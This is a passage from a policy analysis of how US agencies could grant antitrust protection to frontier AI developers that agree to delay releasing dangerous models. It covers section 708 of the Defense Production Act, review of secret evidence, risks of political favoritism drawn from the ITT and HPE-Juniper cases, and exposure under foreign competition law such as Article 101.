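The government has mostly used section 708 to increase the supply of something. The FTC gives the example of an agreement to make ships available to the military in an emergency. During the pandemic, the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which is part of Homeland Security, made agreements with manufacturers and distributors of medical supplies to coordinate information sharing. In May 2025 Trump ordered the energy secretary to seek agreements among nuclear companies, including agreements to buy enriched uranium together, and the Energy Department set up a consortium that summer.

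The pandemic agreements suggest how long the process takes. Trump delegated the power to the secretaries of homeland security and health on March 27, 2020, and FEMA's main agreement took effect in August, almost five months later. It took that long even though FEMA already had rules for section 708 agreements and was acting in an emergency. FEMA later acknowledged that it may not have had enough trained staff to manage its work under the act, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). At that pace, developers who began the process when a model crossed their threshold would have no protection during the 90 days, so they would need an approved scheme beforehand.

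Section 708 also may not cover an agreement to hold a product back. Until 2009, agreements under the section had to serve preparedness programs and the expansion of production and supply. Congress then replaced that requirement with a general reference to national defense, which the act defines to include protecting critical infrastructure. An agreement to keep a powerful hacking tool off the market could fit that definition. But the section's heading still refers to expanding production capacity, and the FTC describes the agreements as a way to solve production and distribution problems. A plaintiff would argue that Congress never meant to protect a promise to sell less.

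Section 708 of the Defense Production Act has no expiry date, because the U.S. Code's *Termination of chapter* exempts it from the clause that ends most of the act. A stopgap funding law keeps the expiring sections in force until December 11, 2026. If Congress did not extend them by then, section 708 would survive, but the act's definition of national defense and its general power to demand information from companies would lapse. A sponsor would then have to defend an AI agreement without the definition that best supports it.

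Congress has let most of the act lapse before, in October and November 2025. A House bill, H.R. 7688, would extend the act to September 2031 and create a subcommittee to study how technologies such as AI affect national defense. A House committee approved the bill 41–0 in April, but by mid-August it had no Senate companion, and it will expire when this Congress ends in early January unless it is enacted first. Another short extension may be more likely, since Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026) lists one among the probable outcomes for the laws that expire on the same day as the act.

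### Approving an agreement on secret evidence

If an agency approved the example agreement because of the intercepted conversation, a smaller developer that believed the leaders had exaggerated the danger could criticize the shared test and the length of the wait. But it would not know what the criminals had said, so it could not argue that they were boasting or that its own older model already did what they wanted.

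Judges can read classified documents in private. Under section 708, someone who is refused a transcript or an agreement can challenge the refusal in the federal trial court in Washington. The judge decides the matter afresh, and the government has to justify the refusal. But a judge who reads the evidence alone hears only the government's explanation of it, and courts usually defer to the executive branch on national security. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court said that judges had traditionally been reluctant to intrude on military and national security decisions.

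In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), a federal appeals court reviewed an order that made a Chinese-owned company give up wind farm projects near a Navy site in Oregon. The court held that the company had a right to see and respond to the unclassified evidence against it, but no right to see the classified evidence. A developer that objected to its competitors' certificate would have a weaker claim to see even the unclassified evidence because, unlike that company, it would not be losing its own property.

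Congress would learn more than the rivals, but only a few of its members and staff would see the key evidence. A sponsor under section 708 must report on each agreement at least once a year, and it would probably send any classified part only to committees with cleared staff. Secrecy would also make mistakes hard to find later. If no attack came, people outside the agency could not tell whether the delay had prevented one or the intelligence had been wrong.

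### Cleared reviewers, public summaries and audits

Congress could reduce the problem by letting a panel of reviewers with security clearances examine the evidence on behalf of excluded companies. Courts already rely on cleared defense lawyers in some espionage and terrorism trials. A lawyer who could not discuss the evidence with the client could test its logic but might miss a technical error, so the panel would need to include engineers. Clearances can take months, so Congress would have to set up the panel before any application arrived.

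The executive branch also controls security clearances. In 2025 Trump ordered agencies to suspend the clearances of lawyers at several firms whose work he objected to. Federal judges blocked the orders, but a reviewer might still hesitate to challenge a certificate that the White House wanted.

A public summary would have fewer drawbacks. The agency could state what kind of attack it feared, what the model could do in general terms, and how long the delay would last. Very little of the evidence about competition is classified, so Congress could also require the agency to publish its estimate of the harm to customers and rivals and let them dispute it. This would be of limited help, because the decision in the break-even example depended mainly on the chance of an attack, and the evidence for that would stay secret.

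Inspectors general, the watchdogs inside federal agencies, could check afterward whether the intelligence supported the certificate. An audit would come too late to affect a 90-day delay but could improve a testing scheme that lasted several years. Their jobs are not secure either. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general in one night, including the Pentagon's. A judge later ruled that he had broken the law but did not reinstate them.

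Congress could also guarantee its own access, as it did in a similar antitrust exemption for energy agreements. That exemption, as published on govinfo, gives representatives of congressional committees the right to attend meetings and receive transcripts within 14 days. With a 90-day delay, this might be the most useful protection, because committee staff could read the record early in the wait. But they would be checking on behalf of the public, and the companies with the strongest reason to find an error still could not see the evidence.

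### A customer that blacklisted a developer

The Defense Department would have to judge companies it buys from. In July 2025 it signed a contract with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. It made similar deals with OpenAI in June and with Google and xAI in July. Any three frontier developers that proposed a delay would probably include at least one of its suppliers.

The contract with Anthropic led to a dispute. The company wanted assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, while the Pentagon wanted to use them for any lawful purpose. In February 2026, Trump and Hegseth accused Anthropic of endangering national security, and the government designated the company a supply chain risk. The Pentagon began removing Claude from its systems and barred contractors from using it in their work for the department.

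Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two separate legal provisions. In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco found one of the designations unlawful. *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'* (Kelley, 2026) reported that she called it retaliation and found no meaningful threat to national security in the company's products. She concluded that officials had wanted to make an example of Anthropic for criticizing the government.

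On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority held that the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would alter Claude to stop it from doing military work the contract allowed. The judges did not dispute Lin's conclusions, but they said the designation did not depend on whether the company's motives were good or bad. In dissent, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson argued that the law did not treat a contractor's open enforcement of its own restrictions as a supply chain risk (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026).

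The panel postponed the effect of its ruling, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), and Anthropic said it was considering further review. Lin's decision remained in force, and neither case barred the rest of the government from using Claude.

These rulings concern purchasing, and a court might review an antitrust certificate more strictly. Still, the appeals court accepted the Pentagon's fear as reasonable even though another judge had found that officials were retaliating against the company. A developer that the department refused to certify could have the same difficulty challenging the decision in court, especially if the reasons were classified.

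The disagreement was also about the kind of safeguard the example agreement would test. The three developers would hold back a model until its safeguards worked, and those safeguards are largely refusals that the developer builds in. The Pentagon treated a developer's power to build in refusals as a danger. It was concerned with military tasks, not criminal hacking, but officials who want a model without a developer's restrictions may not be the best judges of whether those restrictions are strong enough.

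Being a customer could also make the department a better certifier. A cartel would harm it as it would any other buyer, so it would have a reason to question a delay that served only the sellers. But it could avoid most of the harm by asking for the new models during the delay. That might be sensible if soldiers needed them for defense, but the department would then be approving a delay that only other customers faced, while the three developers kept earning money from the models they were withholding.

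The conflict extends to the NSA, which is part of the Defense Department. The NSA breaks into foreign networks, sometimes through unfixed software flaws. It reportedly used one flaw in Microsoft Windows for years before someone stole its hacking tool and published it in 2017. Criminals then used the tool in the worldwide WannaCry attack. A delay that gave software makers time to repair flaws could close some of the NSA's routes into foreign systems.

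Homeland Security is better placed to certify. Its cyber agency is not a major buyer of frontier models and gains when software makers fix flaws, and FEMA has already run agreements under section 708. But the cyber agency relies on other agencies for most of its intelligence and on largely voluntary reports from companies for most of its information about incidents. It also lost about a third of its staff in 2025, so it would have fewer people to oversee three of the most complex companies in the country.

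## Could clearance be traded for political favors?

The president can dismiss the officials who run every agency compared so far, including the FTC, which lost its removal protection in June 2026. A president, or an appointee eager to please one, could therefore grant or deny certificates for reasons unrelated to safety or competition. Critics have accused the Justice Department of something similar in two large merger settlements, in 1971 and 2025.

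### Why a certificate would be easy to trade

An agency could grant, refuse or revoke a certificate, and customers and excluded rivals would suffer most of the harm from a bad decision. Under a secret procedure like the one in the CATS Act, they might never learn why the agency had approved an agreement, or that the agreement existed.

Companies would give something in return for a certificate, though less than their legal risk suggests. Suppose, with invented figures, that customers could prove $1 billion in losses from the example agreement and had a 20% chance of winning in court. With triple damages, the developers' expected cost would be

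20% × 3 × $1 billion = $600 million.

Developers without a certificate could avoid this cost by not signing the agreement, so before the delay an official could demand no more than the delay was worth to the developers. After the delay, they could no longer avoid the risk, and if the agency could revoke protection for past conduct, an official could threaten them with the whole $600 million. Congress could remove most of that threat by copying section 708, under which revocation affects only later conduct.

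Officials could abuse the power in three ways. They could favor an ally by approving a weak agreement, though rivals could then attack the certificate. They could punish a critic by rejecting a good agreement. If one of the three developers had offended the White House, a refusal would also hurt its two partners, who might reapply without it. Finally, officials could demand an unrelated concession in return for approval, such as a new data center in a particular state. This would be the hardest abuse to detect, because the certificate itself might be reasonable.

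### ITT and the Nixon White House

In 1969 the Justice Department sued ITT, a conglomerate, over several acquisitions, including the Hartford Fire Insurance Company. The department settled in 1971, letting ITT keep Hartford if it sold several smaller subsidiaries. In 1972 the Senate questioned Richard Kleindienst, who had been involved in the case as deputy attorney general, about whether ITT had won the settlement by offering to help pay for that year's Republican convention.

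Prosecutors never charged anyone with making that trade. But a White House tape recorded President Nixon telephoning Kleindienst in April 1971, ordering him to drop an appeal in one of the ITT cases, and threatening to fire Richard McLaren, the head of the Antitrust Division. Two days later Attorney General John Mitchell talked Nixon out of dropping the appeal, which went ahead before the settlement. Kleindienst had told senators that the White House had not pressured him, and in 1974 he pleaded guilty to a misdemeanor over that testimony.

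On the tape, Nixon complained that McLaren was stirring up trouble over conglomerates. That is a policy reason, and a president is entitled to an antitrust policy, but the public learned of it only because Nixon recorded his own calls.

### Hewlett Packard Enterprise and Juniper

In January 2025 the Justice Department sued to stop Hewlett Packard Enterprise from buying Juniper Networks for $14 billion. The two companies were the second- and third-largest American suppliers of wireless networks for large organizations. In late June, less than two weeks before the trial, the department settled. Twelve states and the District of Columbia then obtained documents and testimony about how the settlement was reached. Judge Casey Pitts of the US District Court for the Northern District of California described this evidence in the *Order Granting Motion for Entry of Final Judgment* (2026).

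HPE had hired three lobbyists in January 2025. One of them, William Levi, had helped the incoming administration choose Justice Department officials. He testified that his recommendations "probably" included Gail Slater, who became head of the Antitrust Division, and Stanley Woodward, who later negotiated the settlement. Another, Mike Davis, was an old friend of Slater's.

In April and May HPE proposed to license some of Juniper's software to a competitor. It also offered an "Invest in America" plan, which included more than $70 billion of investment over five years, commitments on jobs and visas, and money for engineering education. The company called some of these commitments "material terms" of a settlement, although they had nothing to do with wireless networks. Slater objected vehemently, according to her principal deputy, Roger Alford. Another of her deputies, Omeed Assefi, had told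 Davis that the Division would consider the plan.

The Division's negotiators wanted HPE to sell a much larger part of the business. On June 5 they rejected its latest offer, and Alford repeatedly told the people at the meeting, "No more lobbyists." HPE then went to the attorney general's chief of staff, Chad Mizelle, and to Woodward, who reached a deal by June 27. HPE agreed to license the software and to sell a product line with about 0.1% of the market. The final settlement did not include the investment plan.

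In July Mizelle fired Alford and William Rinner, who ran merger enforcement. Alford later said publicly that Mizelle and Woodward had "perverted justice". His sworn account is detailed, but parts of it rest on what other people told him.

| Claim | Basis | What the court or the parties said |
|---|---|---|
| Department leaders overrode the Antitrust Division's staff | Documents and testimony | Pitts accepted it |
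| HPE failed to disclose lobbying of security officials | Testimony and meeting records | Pitts found a breach of the disclosure law |
| The department failed to disclose other remedies it had considered | Draft settlements | Pitts found a breach |
| Davis threatened to destroy Slater's job unless she approved the deal | Alford, who says Slater told him | No finding |
| The department fired Alford and Rinner for opposing the deal | Alford, who says he was told so afterward | The department said insubordination; no finding |
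| HPE secretly promised investment in return for approval | Suspicion in public comments | HPE said there was "no side deal"; no finding |

The Justice Department disputed the significance of these events more than the events themselves. At a hearing in March 2026, its lawyer called the states' challenge a "political diversion" and said the court should consider only the settlement's effect on competition (US District Court for the Northern District of California (2026)). After the ruling, a senior Division official dismissed the challenge as a politically motivated masquerade, according to Boursorama's *Un juge américain valide le rachat de Juniper par HPE*. The department also said the disclosure failures had no consequences.

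The settlement may have been defensible on its merits. The combined company would have had about 27% of the market, below the 30% at which courts presume a merger is illegal, and Pitts noted that the Division's own staff may have advised against suing in 2024. A certificate could likewise be reasonable but improperly obtained, and a judge who reviewed only the certificate itself would miss the problem.

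### Slater's departure

On February 12, 2026, Slater announced that she was leaving the Antitrust Division and gave no reason. Collins reported in *Justice Department's antitrust chief has been fired, sources say* (2026) that the administration had forced her out after months of conflict with Attorney General Pam Bondi and the White House.

Anonymous sources gave several explanations for Slater's dismissal. In CBS News' *Trump officials oust Abigail Slater as DOJ's antitrust chief, sources say*, they said officials believed she had undermined pending cases and disobeyed instructions, including on foreign travel. Semafor's *US government’s antitrust chief ousted* (2026) described a series of disputes she lost with leaders who wanted lighter enforcement, most recently over settlement talks with Live Nation. Alford testified that Davis had lobbied President Trump to dismiss her. Senator Elizabeth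 Warren said the dismissal "looks like corruption", but no court or inspector has found this. These accounts could all be partly true.

An official who certified AI agreements would know that Slater had opposed her superiors on HPE and, whatever the reason, lost her job within eight months of the settlement. Woodward, who had negotiated it, took over the Division that summer.

Trump had also intervened openly in one of Slater's cases in December 2025, when he pardoned Tim Leiweke, a venue executive whom the Division had charged with rigging the bidding for a public university's project. A president could already protect AI executives from federal prosecution in the same way. But a pardon would not stop customers or states from suing their companies, so developers would still want a certificate.

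### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, Trump and the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page document calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent board oversight. Trump described it as "morally binding", but it is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), so it does not protect anyone from an antitrust suit.

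A certifier who answered to the president would still have to take the accord into account. Trump presented it as proof that the industry could police itself, so refusing an agreement among its signatories might look like contradicting him, and approving a delay might look worse. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. To obtain a certificate, the three developers would have to do nearly the opposite and tell the government that their models were too dangerous to release.

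The accord could also become an informal requirement for clearance. A certifier might treat a signature as evidence of good conduct, which would disadvantage developers that were not invited or did not want to sign. Congress could prevent this by barring the certifier from considering membership in any voluntary agreement with the White House.

There is some evidence that the accord was not a reward for loyalty. Anthropic signed it even though its chief executive, Dario Amodei, is unpopular with Trump's supporters and the company was fighting the Pentagon in court. Amodei called the accord only "a start".

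Trump has also intervened for another signatory, Nvidia. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, who had cultivated a close relationship with Trump, resigned on November 12 after admitting an affair with a woman whom US officials suspected of working for Chinese intelligence. The board said it did not intend to bring him back, but reversed itself within a week after Trump and Vice President JD Vance pressed the directors, according to Lau and colleagues. The example agreement would not reduce Nvidia's sales much, because training continues during the wait. An agreement to limit computing power would, and a certifier considering one would know that the president had just helped Nvidia's chief executive.

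### What the Tunney Act exposes

Congress passed the Tunney Act in 1974, largely in response to the ITT affair. When the Justice Department wants a court to approve an antitrust settlement, it must publish the terms, explain them, list the alternatives it considered and answer public comments. The companies must disclose their lobbying. A judge then decides whether the settlement is in the public interest.

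Judges have seldom rejected the department's antitrust settlements. One rejected a settlement with Microsoft in 1995, and an appeals court overruled him. Congress strengthened the law in 2004, but in the HPE case Pitts still approved a deal that he thought might lessen competition. He could not block the merger, and if he had rejected the settlement, the department could have dropped its lawsuit and left the merger in place without conditions. He also held that he could not reject the settlement solely because of how the parties had reached it.

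Legal experts in the Daily Journal's *HPE-Juniper ruling raises questions about future of Tunney Act* (2026) asked whether the Tunney Act had become a dead letter. A law professor drew the opposite lesson in Ghosh's *HPE-Juniper Settlement Teaches Key Tunney Act Lessons*, which cites the act's "continued viability". California's attorney general, one of the losing parties, said the administration had threatened to dismiss the case (California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement in Response to Court Approval*). Pitts made the weaker claim that there was at least a reasonable chance of a dismissal.

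A judge would have more power over an AI certificate than over a merger settlement. Rejecting a settlement can leave the public with less protection, but canceling a certificate would restore the ordinary antitrust laws, and customers and states could sue. The HPE case is therefore a better guide to how hard it is to uncover a political deal than to whether a court could undo one.

### Testing the safeguards

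Publishing applications and reasons would let rivals see what the agency had approved, but the reasons might be incomplete. In the HPE case, the department's public explanation listed a trial as the only alternative it had considered. HPE's chief operating and legal officer had sent Woodward a draft of that explanation, and Rinner testified that the department made few significant changes. A staff recommendation, like the one Congress could require at the Antitrust Division, would reveal such omissions if the certifier had to publish it alongside its reasons.

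Judicial review would give those reasons some force, because courts can reject an official explanation that is a pretext. The Supreme Court did so in 2019 when it stopped the commerce secretary from adding a citizenship question to the census. But that case had an unusually full record of internal messages, which a smaller developer would rarely have.

The developer would also need standing, which means showing that the certificate harmed it. This could be difficult, since a company outside the example agreement can keep selling while the leaders wait. Its best argument would be that buyers were starting to require the shared test. Customers who wanted the new models would have a clearer injury, but few would lose enough to make a lawsuit worth the cost. A critic whose application was refused would easily have standing but might be afraid to sue an agency it would have to deal with again.

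Time is another obstacle. Pitts ruled 411 days after the parties filed the settlement, more than four times the length of the example delay. By January 2026 HPE's lawyer said the companies were "quite far along" in combining their businesses, and Pitts declined to stop them (Bloomberg's *HPE-Juniper Integration Allowed as Judge Reviews Settlement*). Congress could require courts to hear challenges to AI certificates within two or three weeks, but the judge might then have to rule before the challengers had questioned any officials.

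Logs of political contacts could shorten that search. The Tunney Act already requires companies to report their contacts with the government, but HPE left out its lobbying of the CIA and the Pentagon, arguing that the conversations were not about the settlement. Pitts disagreed but imposed no penalty. Congress could set a stronger sanction for certificates, under which a company loses its protection if it knowingly conceals a contact.

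The Tunney Act's reporting duty also covers only what companies and their representatives say to officials. It would not have revealed Nixon's call to Kleindienst, even though the ITT affair prompted the law. Congress could require the certifying agency to log every message from the White House or members of Congress about an application. A president might claim that some messages were privileged, but the agency could still record that the contact occurred.

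Deadlines would protect critics best, because an agency could not punish a company by ignoring its application. They would do less to prevent a deal that both the agency and the company wanted. HPE and the Justice Department, for example, settled their terms in the last days before the trial, and one draft arrived at 4:54 a.m. on the day they filed.

Automatic expiry would limit the harm from a certificate granted as a favor, though the example agreement hardly needs it because it ends after 90 days. But if developers had to renew the certificate for a three-year testing scheme every year, officials would have two more opportunities to ask for something in return than under a single fixed term.

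State attorneys general have the best recent record of resisting federal settlements. Their investigation uncovered most of what the public knows about the HPE deal. In June 2026 the Justice Department closed its review of Paramount's purchase of Warner Bros. Discovery without conditions. In July about a dozen states won a court order suspending the deal, and they later settled for concessions, as Law360's *States Settle Challenge Of Paramount's Warner Bros. Deal* reported.

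State attorneys general don't answer to the president, but they can still be partisan. All the states that fought the HPE settlement in court had Democratic attorneys general, and a Democratic president's certificates might attract mostly Republican challengers. If every state could sue at any time, a certificate would be almost useless to developers. Congress could instead give states an automatic right to join a single early challenge and bar their antitrust suits afterward. In the HPE case, the states had to ask Judge Pitts for permission to take part, which the Tunney Act did not require him to grant.

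### Which agencies are most exposed?

The risk of a political trade depends on how many officials have to agree, what else the agency could offer or threaten, and what outsiders would see. The ranking below, from most to least exposed, is a judgment based on how the agencies are structured.

| Candidate | Who would have to agree | Other leverage over developers | What outsiders would see |
|---|---|---|---|
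| Defense Department, including the NSA | Defense secretary | Contracts and blacklisting | Little, because the evidence is classified |
| Commerce Department, including CAISI and the office in the FRONTIER Act | Commerce secretary | Export licenses and controls | Public notice, if Congress copied the export certificates |
| Antitrust Division | Attorney General or a delegate | Merger reviews and prosecutions | Request and answer, if Congress copied business review letters |
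| Homeland Security, under section 708 | The secretary and the Attorney General | Relatively little | Notices and partial transcripts |
| New regulator with its own Senate-confirmed head | One official | Power over AI models | Whatever Congress required |
| FTC | A majority of commissioners | Merger reviews and the current AI investigation | A dissent, if any commissioner disagreed |

This risk is highest at the Defense Department, because it buys from the developers and could hide its reasons. A federal judge found that officials retaliated against Anthropic, although an appeals court upheld a separate designation. The risk is nearly as high at Commerce, because its secretary handles much other business with the same industry, including the chip export approvals that House Democrats are examining.

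The Antitrust Division ranks lower even though it has the most evidence against it. Much of that evidence exists because the Tunney Act brought the HPE settlement before a judge. No similar law opens Commerce's licensing decisions or the Pentagon's purchases to scrutiny by states. The differences near the bottom of the table are small. At the FTC, a president would have to persuade or replace several people instead of one, which makes a trade slower and more visible but not impossible.

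### The case for presidential control

Some political influence over these decisions is legitimate. An agreement to hold back the country's most capable models could affect its defenses, its economy and its position against China. Voters can remove a president who gets that wrong, but not an antitrust economist. Perlman reported that Woodward made a similar argument in defending the role of political appointees, and the Supreme Court's ruling on the FTC supports it. HPE said it had gone over the Division's head because the staff were not taking the merger's national security benefits seriously. Woodward may have agreed with that argument and done no one a favor.

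Moving the decision to Congress would not remove politics from it either. One of the antitrust specialists consulted by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce thought agency guidance was "a step removed from direct politicization" compared with an exemption written by legislators. Another wished for more confidence in today's agencies. Some critics object mainly to the people now in charge. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the companies' request for an exemption a ruse and proposes a structure for safety talks "until real leadership arrives in Washington".

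A president can set policy without deciding each application. For example, a president could publish a rule, applying to every applicant, that the government will approve no delays longer than 30 days, or none that would help China. The rule might be mistaken, but it would not depend on which company had hired a well-connected lobbyist.

Trade law has a model for the rare case in which a president wants to overrule the certifier. The president has 60 days to reject an import ban ordered by the International Trade Commission in a patent case. In 2013 President Obama's trade representative used that power to block a ban on older iPhones and iPads that Samsung had won against Apple, and published a letter giving his reasons. South Korea's government, which expressed concern about the decision, could respond to those reasons. A president who could dismiss the certifier might still prefer to apply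 pressure in a private phone call, so the public override would be of little use unless those calls were logged.

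## Does a US certificate protect firms from foreign competition law?

A US certificate would bind only American courts and enforcers. The three developers in the example agreement also sell their models in Europe, Britain and many other places with their own competition laws. If they left foreign customers out of the delay to avoid those laws, criminals could get the new models through a customer abroad.

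### How competition law crosses borders

Most large economies apply their competition law to agreements made abroad that harm competition in their own markets. American courts did much to establish this principle, known as the effects doctrine. In *United States v. Aluminum Co. of America* (1945), a federal appeals court held that the Sherman Act could reach quotas that foreign producers had agreed on through a Swiss company, if the producers intended to affect US imports and did so.

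American courts also give little weight to another country's permission. In *Hartford Fire Insurance v. California* (1993), London reinsurers argued that British law allowed the conduct that several states were suing them over. The Supreme Court let the case proceed because British law did not require that conduct, so the reinsurers could have obeyed both countries' rules. The United States would have little basis to object if a European court treated an American certificate the same way.

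### The *Wood Pulp* case

In 1984 the European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, fined wood pulp producers from several countries for coordinating the prices they charged European customers. Some of the American producers belonged to KEA, an export association that recommended prices to its members and was exempt from US antitrust law under the Webb-Pomerene Act of 1918. The producers challenged the Commission's jurisdiction before the European Court of Justice in *Ahlström v Commission* (1988), usually called *Wood Pulp*.

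The Court rejected the challenge. It reasoned that companies could easily evade the law if its reach depended on where they formed an agreement, so the Court based its decision on where they implemented it. The producers had implemented theirs in Europe by selling there at coordinated prices, whether or not they had a European office.

KEA's members also argued that the fines harmed the American interest in promoting exports, and that a country should use its powers with moderation when its law and another country's give a company contradictory orders. The Court did not decide whether international law contains such a rule, because it saw no contradiction in this case: the Webb-Pomerene Act allowed the producers to form an export cartel but did not require it. The Court dismissed the argument from comity, the restraint that countries show out of respect for one another's laws, as another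 way of disputing jurisdiction. It also noted that the US authorities had raised no objection about jurisdiction when the Commission consulted them.

The Court annulled the decision against KEA itself because the association's recommendations could not be distinguished from its members' own agreements and it had played no separate role in carrying them out. The outside laboratory in the example agreement would have a weaker case for avoiding liability, since it would run the test and check that nobody released early. DLA Piper's *Algorithm to Advantage* notes that European authorities can hold those who knowingly help a cartel liable even if they do not sell in the market. The Court confirmed this in 2015, when it upheld fines on a consultancy that had organized a cartel's meetings.

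*Wood Pulp* is a stronger precedent on jurisdiction than on the facts, because in 1993 the Court annulled most of the Commission's findings about prices after concluding that the producers' similar prices had other plausible explanations. The developers would probably fail today if they argued that the pulp producers sold their product in Europe, whereas a delay consists of not selling. In *Intel v Commission* (2017), the Court accepted that EU law also covers conduct with foreseeable, immediate and substantial effects in Europe, and withholding three leading models for 90 days would probably have such effects.

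### When compulsion or comity helps

A company can sometimes defend itself by showing that a foreign government ordered it to act as it did, a defense American lawyers call foreign sovereign compulsion. This defense does not fit a certificate, because developers request the certificate and may then decline to use it.

Comity has helped companies in a few cases, though slowly. American buyers sued Chinese vitamin C manufacturers in 2005 for fixing export prices, and a jury found against the manufacturers. China's government told the courts that it had required the coordination, and in 2021 a federal appeals court ruled for the manufacturers on comity grounds. The US government could not truthfully tell a European court that it had required the example agreement.

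A government order would protect developers better than a certificate. When the Commerce Department put two of Anthropic's models under export controls, the company had no lawful choice about foreign sales while the controls lasted. But an order that blocked a model's release only in the United States would not cover an agreement among three companies to withhold it from customers in Germany as well.

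### P3: approved in Washington, blocked in Beijing

The nearest modern parallel to a certificate that failed abroad is the P3 Network, a container shipping alliance announced in June 2013 by the three largest lines, Maersk, MSC and CMA CGM. It would have pooled 255 ships on the main east–west routes, while each company kept its own sales and pricing.

The US Federal Maritime Commission let the P3 agreement take effect in March 2014, over one dissent. The European Commission closed its file on June 3. Two weeks later China's Ministry of Commerce prohibited the plan, and the partners abandoned it everywhere the same day, according to Maersk's *The P3 Network will not be implemented following decision by China* (2014). The Federal Maritime Commission said the next day, in its *Commission Statement on the P3 Agreement* (2014), that the American decision "remains in effect" unless the parties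 withdrew, but with the plan abandoned, that decision had no practical value.

The American review covered the trans-Pacific and trans-Atlantic routes, while the Chinese ministry objected to the Asia–Europe route, so the two decisions did not quite contradict each other. The partners held 46.7% of capacity on the Asia–Europe route, and the ministry ruled that they had not proved that the plan's benefits outweighed its harm or that it served the public interest (MOFCOM (2014)). An American certifier could likewise judge the US market correctly and miss a problem in a country where the three developers face fewer rivals.

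Lawyers disagreed about China's motives. Jones Day's *Antitrust Alert* (2014) concluded that the ministry was most willing to intervene when Chinese companies' interests were at stake, even if those companies competed with the parties. The Chinese shipowners' association had campaigned against P3, and Chinese law required the ministry to consider national economic development. But Skadden's *Navigating Chinese Merger Control* (2014) said the competition concerns looked legitimate too, since the American dissenter had called P3 effectively a merger and South Korea had opened its own investigation.

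China treated P3 as a merger, which needs approval in advance. Orrick's *China's MOFCOM Blocks P3 Alliance Despite EU, US Non-Opposition* called the reasons for that treatment unclear. An AI delay combines no operations, so foreign authorities would more likely investigate it afterward. The shipping case is still a useful guide to timing, since the Chinese review took nine months from the first filing. Maersk and MSC announced a smaller arrangement without CMA CGM within weeks of the decision, and it began in 2015.

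### Article 101 and the example agreement

Article 101(1) of the EU's main economic treaty bans agreements between companies that may affect trade between member states and have the object or effect of restricting competition. Its examples include agreements that limit production or "technical development". *Artificial Intelligence & Antitrust (2021)*, a law article, tested fourteen forms of AI cooperation against this ban and suggested safeguards for those that conflicted with it.

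In 2021 the European Commission fined BMW and the Volkswagen group €875 million for a cartel that limited technical development. They and Daimler had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler paid no fine because it had reported the cartel. AI developers would be withholding dangerous technology, not an improvement that protects the public as the carmakers did, but their agreement would also stop rivals from competing to offer better technology.

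A good purpose would not take the agreement outside the ban. In 2008 the Court considered a plan for some Irish beef processors to pay others to close, which was meant to fix the industry's overcapacity. It held that the plan could have the object of restricting competition even if it also had legitimate aims. Other rulings let professional bodies and sports federations restrict competition for public-interest reasons, but the Court ruled in 2023 that this does not cover agreements whose object is to restrict competition.

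European law does give the companies a way to justify their agreement, which American law after *Professional Engineers* does not. Under Article 101(3), an agreement is legal if the companies prove that it meets four conditions.

| Condition | What the developers would argue | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| It improves production or distribution, or promotes technical or economic progress | The wait makes the models safer and prevents attacks | Preventing harm to outsiders is not obviously progress in making or selling AI |
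| Consumers get a fair share of the benefit | Banks and hospitals buy AI models and also suffer cyberattacks | Many victims would never have bought a model |
| Every restriction is indispensable | None of the three would wait while the others sold | OpenAI paused some of its training without an agreement |
| Competition survives for a substantial part of the products | Smaller and open-weight developers keep selling, and the wait ends after 90 days | The three leaders stop competing over what buyers may value most |

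The consumers' share is probably the most contested condition. Under the Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, benefits to society can count if the people who receive them overlap substantially with the buyers. In 2025 the Commission gave a favorable opinion on an agreement among French winegrowers to promote greener production. Wolters Kluwer's *Main Developments in Competition Law and Policy 2025* describes the reasoning as more flexible about benefits such as environmental protection. But the agreement did not raise prices appreciably or shut out rivals, and the growers could ask for the opinion under a special rule for agriculture that has no equivalent for AI developers.

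Companies also cannot get a European certificate. Constantin (2026) points out in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* that the EU abolished individual exemptions in 2004, so companies must now judge for themselves whether they meet the conditions. She concludes that Europe has no waiver to grant, which is slightly too strong, because the Commission may still declare, on its own initiative and in the public interest, that Article 101 does not apply to an agreement. It appears never to have used this power.

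### What a fine could cost

The Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover in the previous business year. Suppose one of the developers had a turnover of $30 billion, including $4 billion from European sales of the models it already offers. The most it could pay would be

10% × $30 billion = $3 billion.

The fine itself starts from the European sales. Under its 2006 guidelines, the Commission takes up to 30% of them for each year of the infringement and counts anything shorter than six months as half a year. For cartels it adds a fixed 15% to 25%. If it used 20% for both parts, the developer would owe

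(20% × $4 billion × ½) + (20% × $4 billion) = $0.4 billion + $0.8 billion = $1.2 billion.

Cutting the wait from 90 days to 30 would not reduce the developer's fine, because both count as half a year. A standing scheme could lead to a much larger fine. If the agreement had been in force for three years and the Commission counted all of them, the formula would give $3.2 billion, which the cap would reduce to $3 billion. For Google DeepMind, the cap would depend on the turnover of the whole parent group.

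The Commission might well be lenient. It cut the carmakers' fines by 20% because it had never before punished a cartel solely for limiting technical development. It would also look odd fining companies for being too careful. But national authorities and courts also apply Article 101, and customers can sue for their losses, so firms could still be liable even if the Commission held back.

### British and Chinese law

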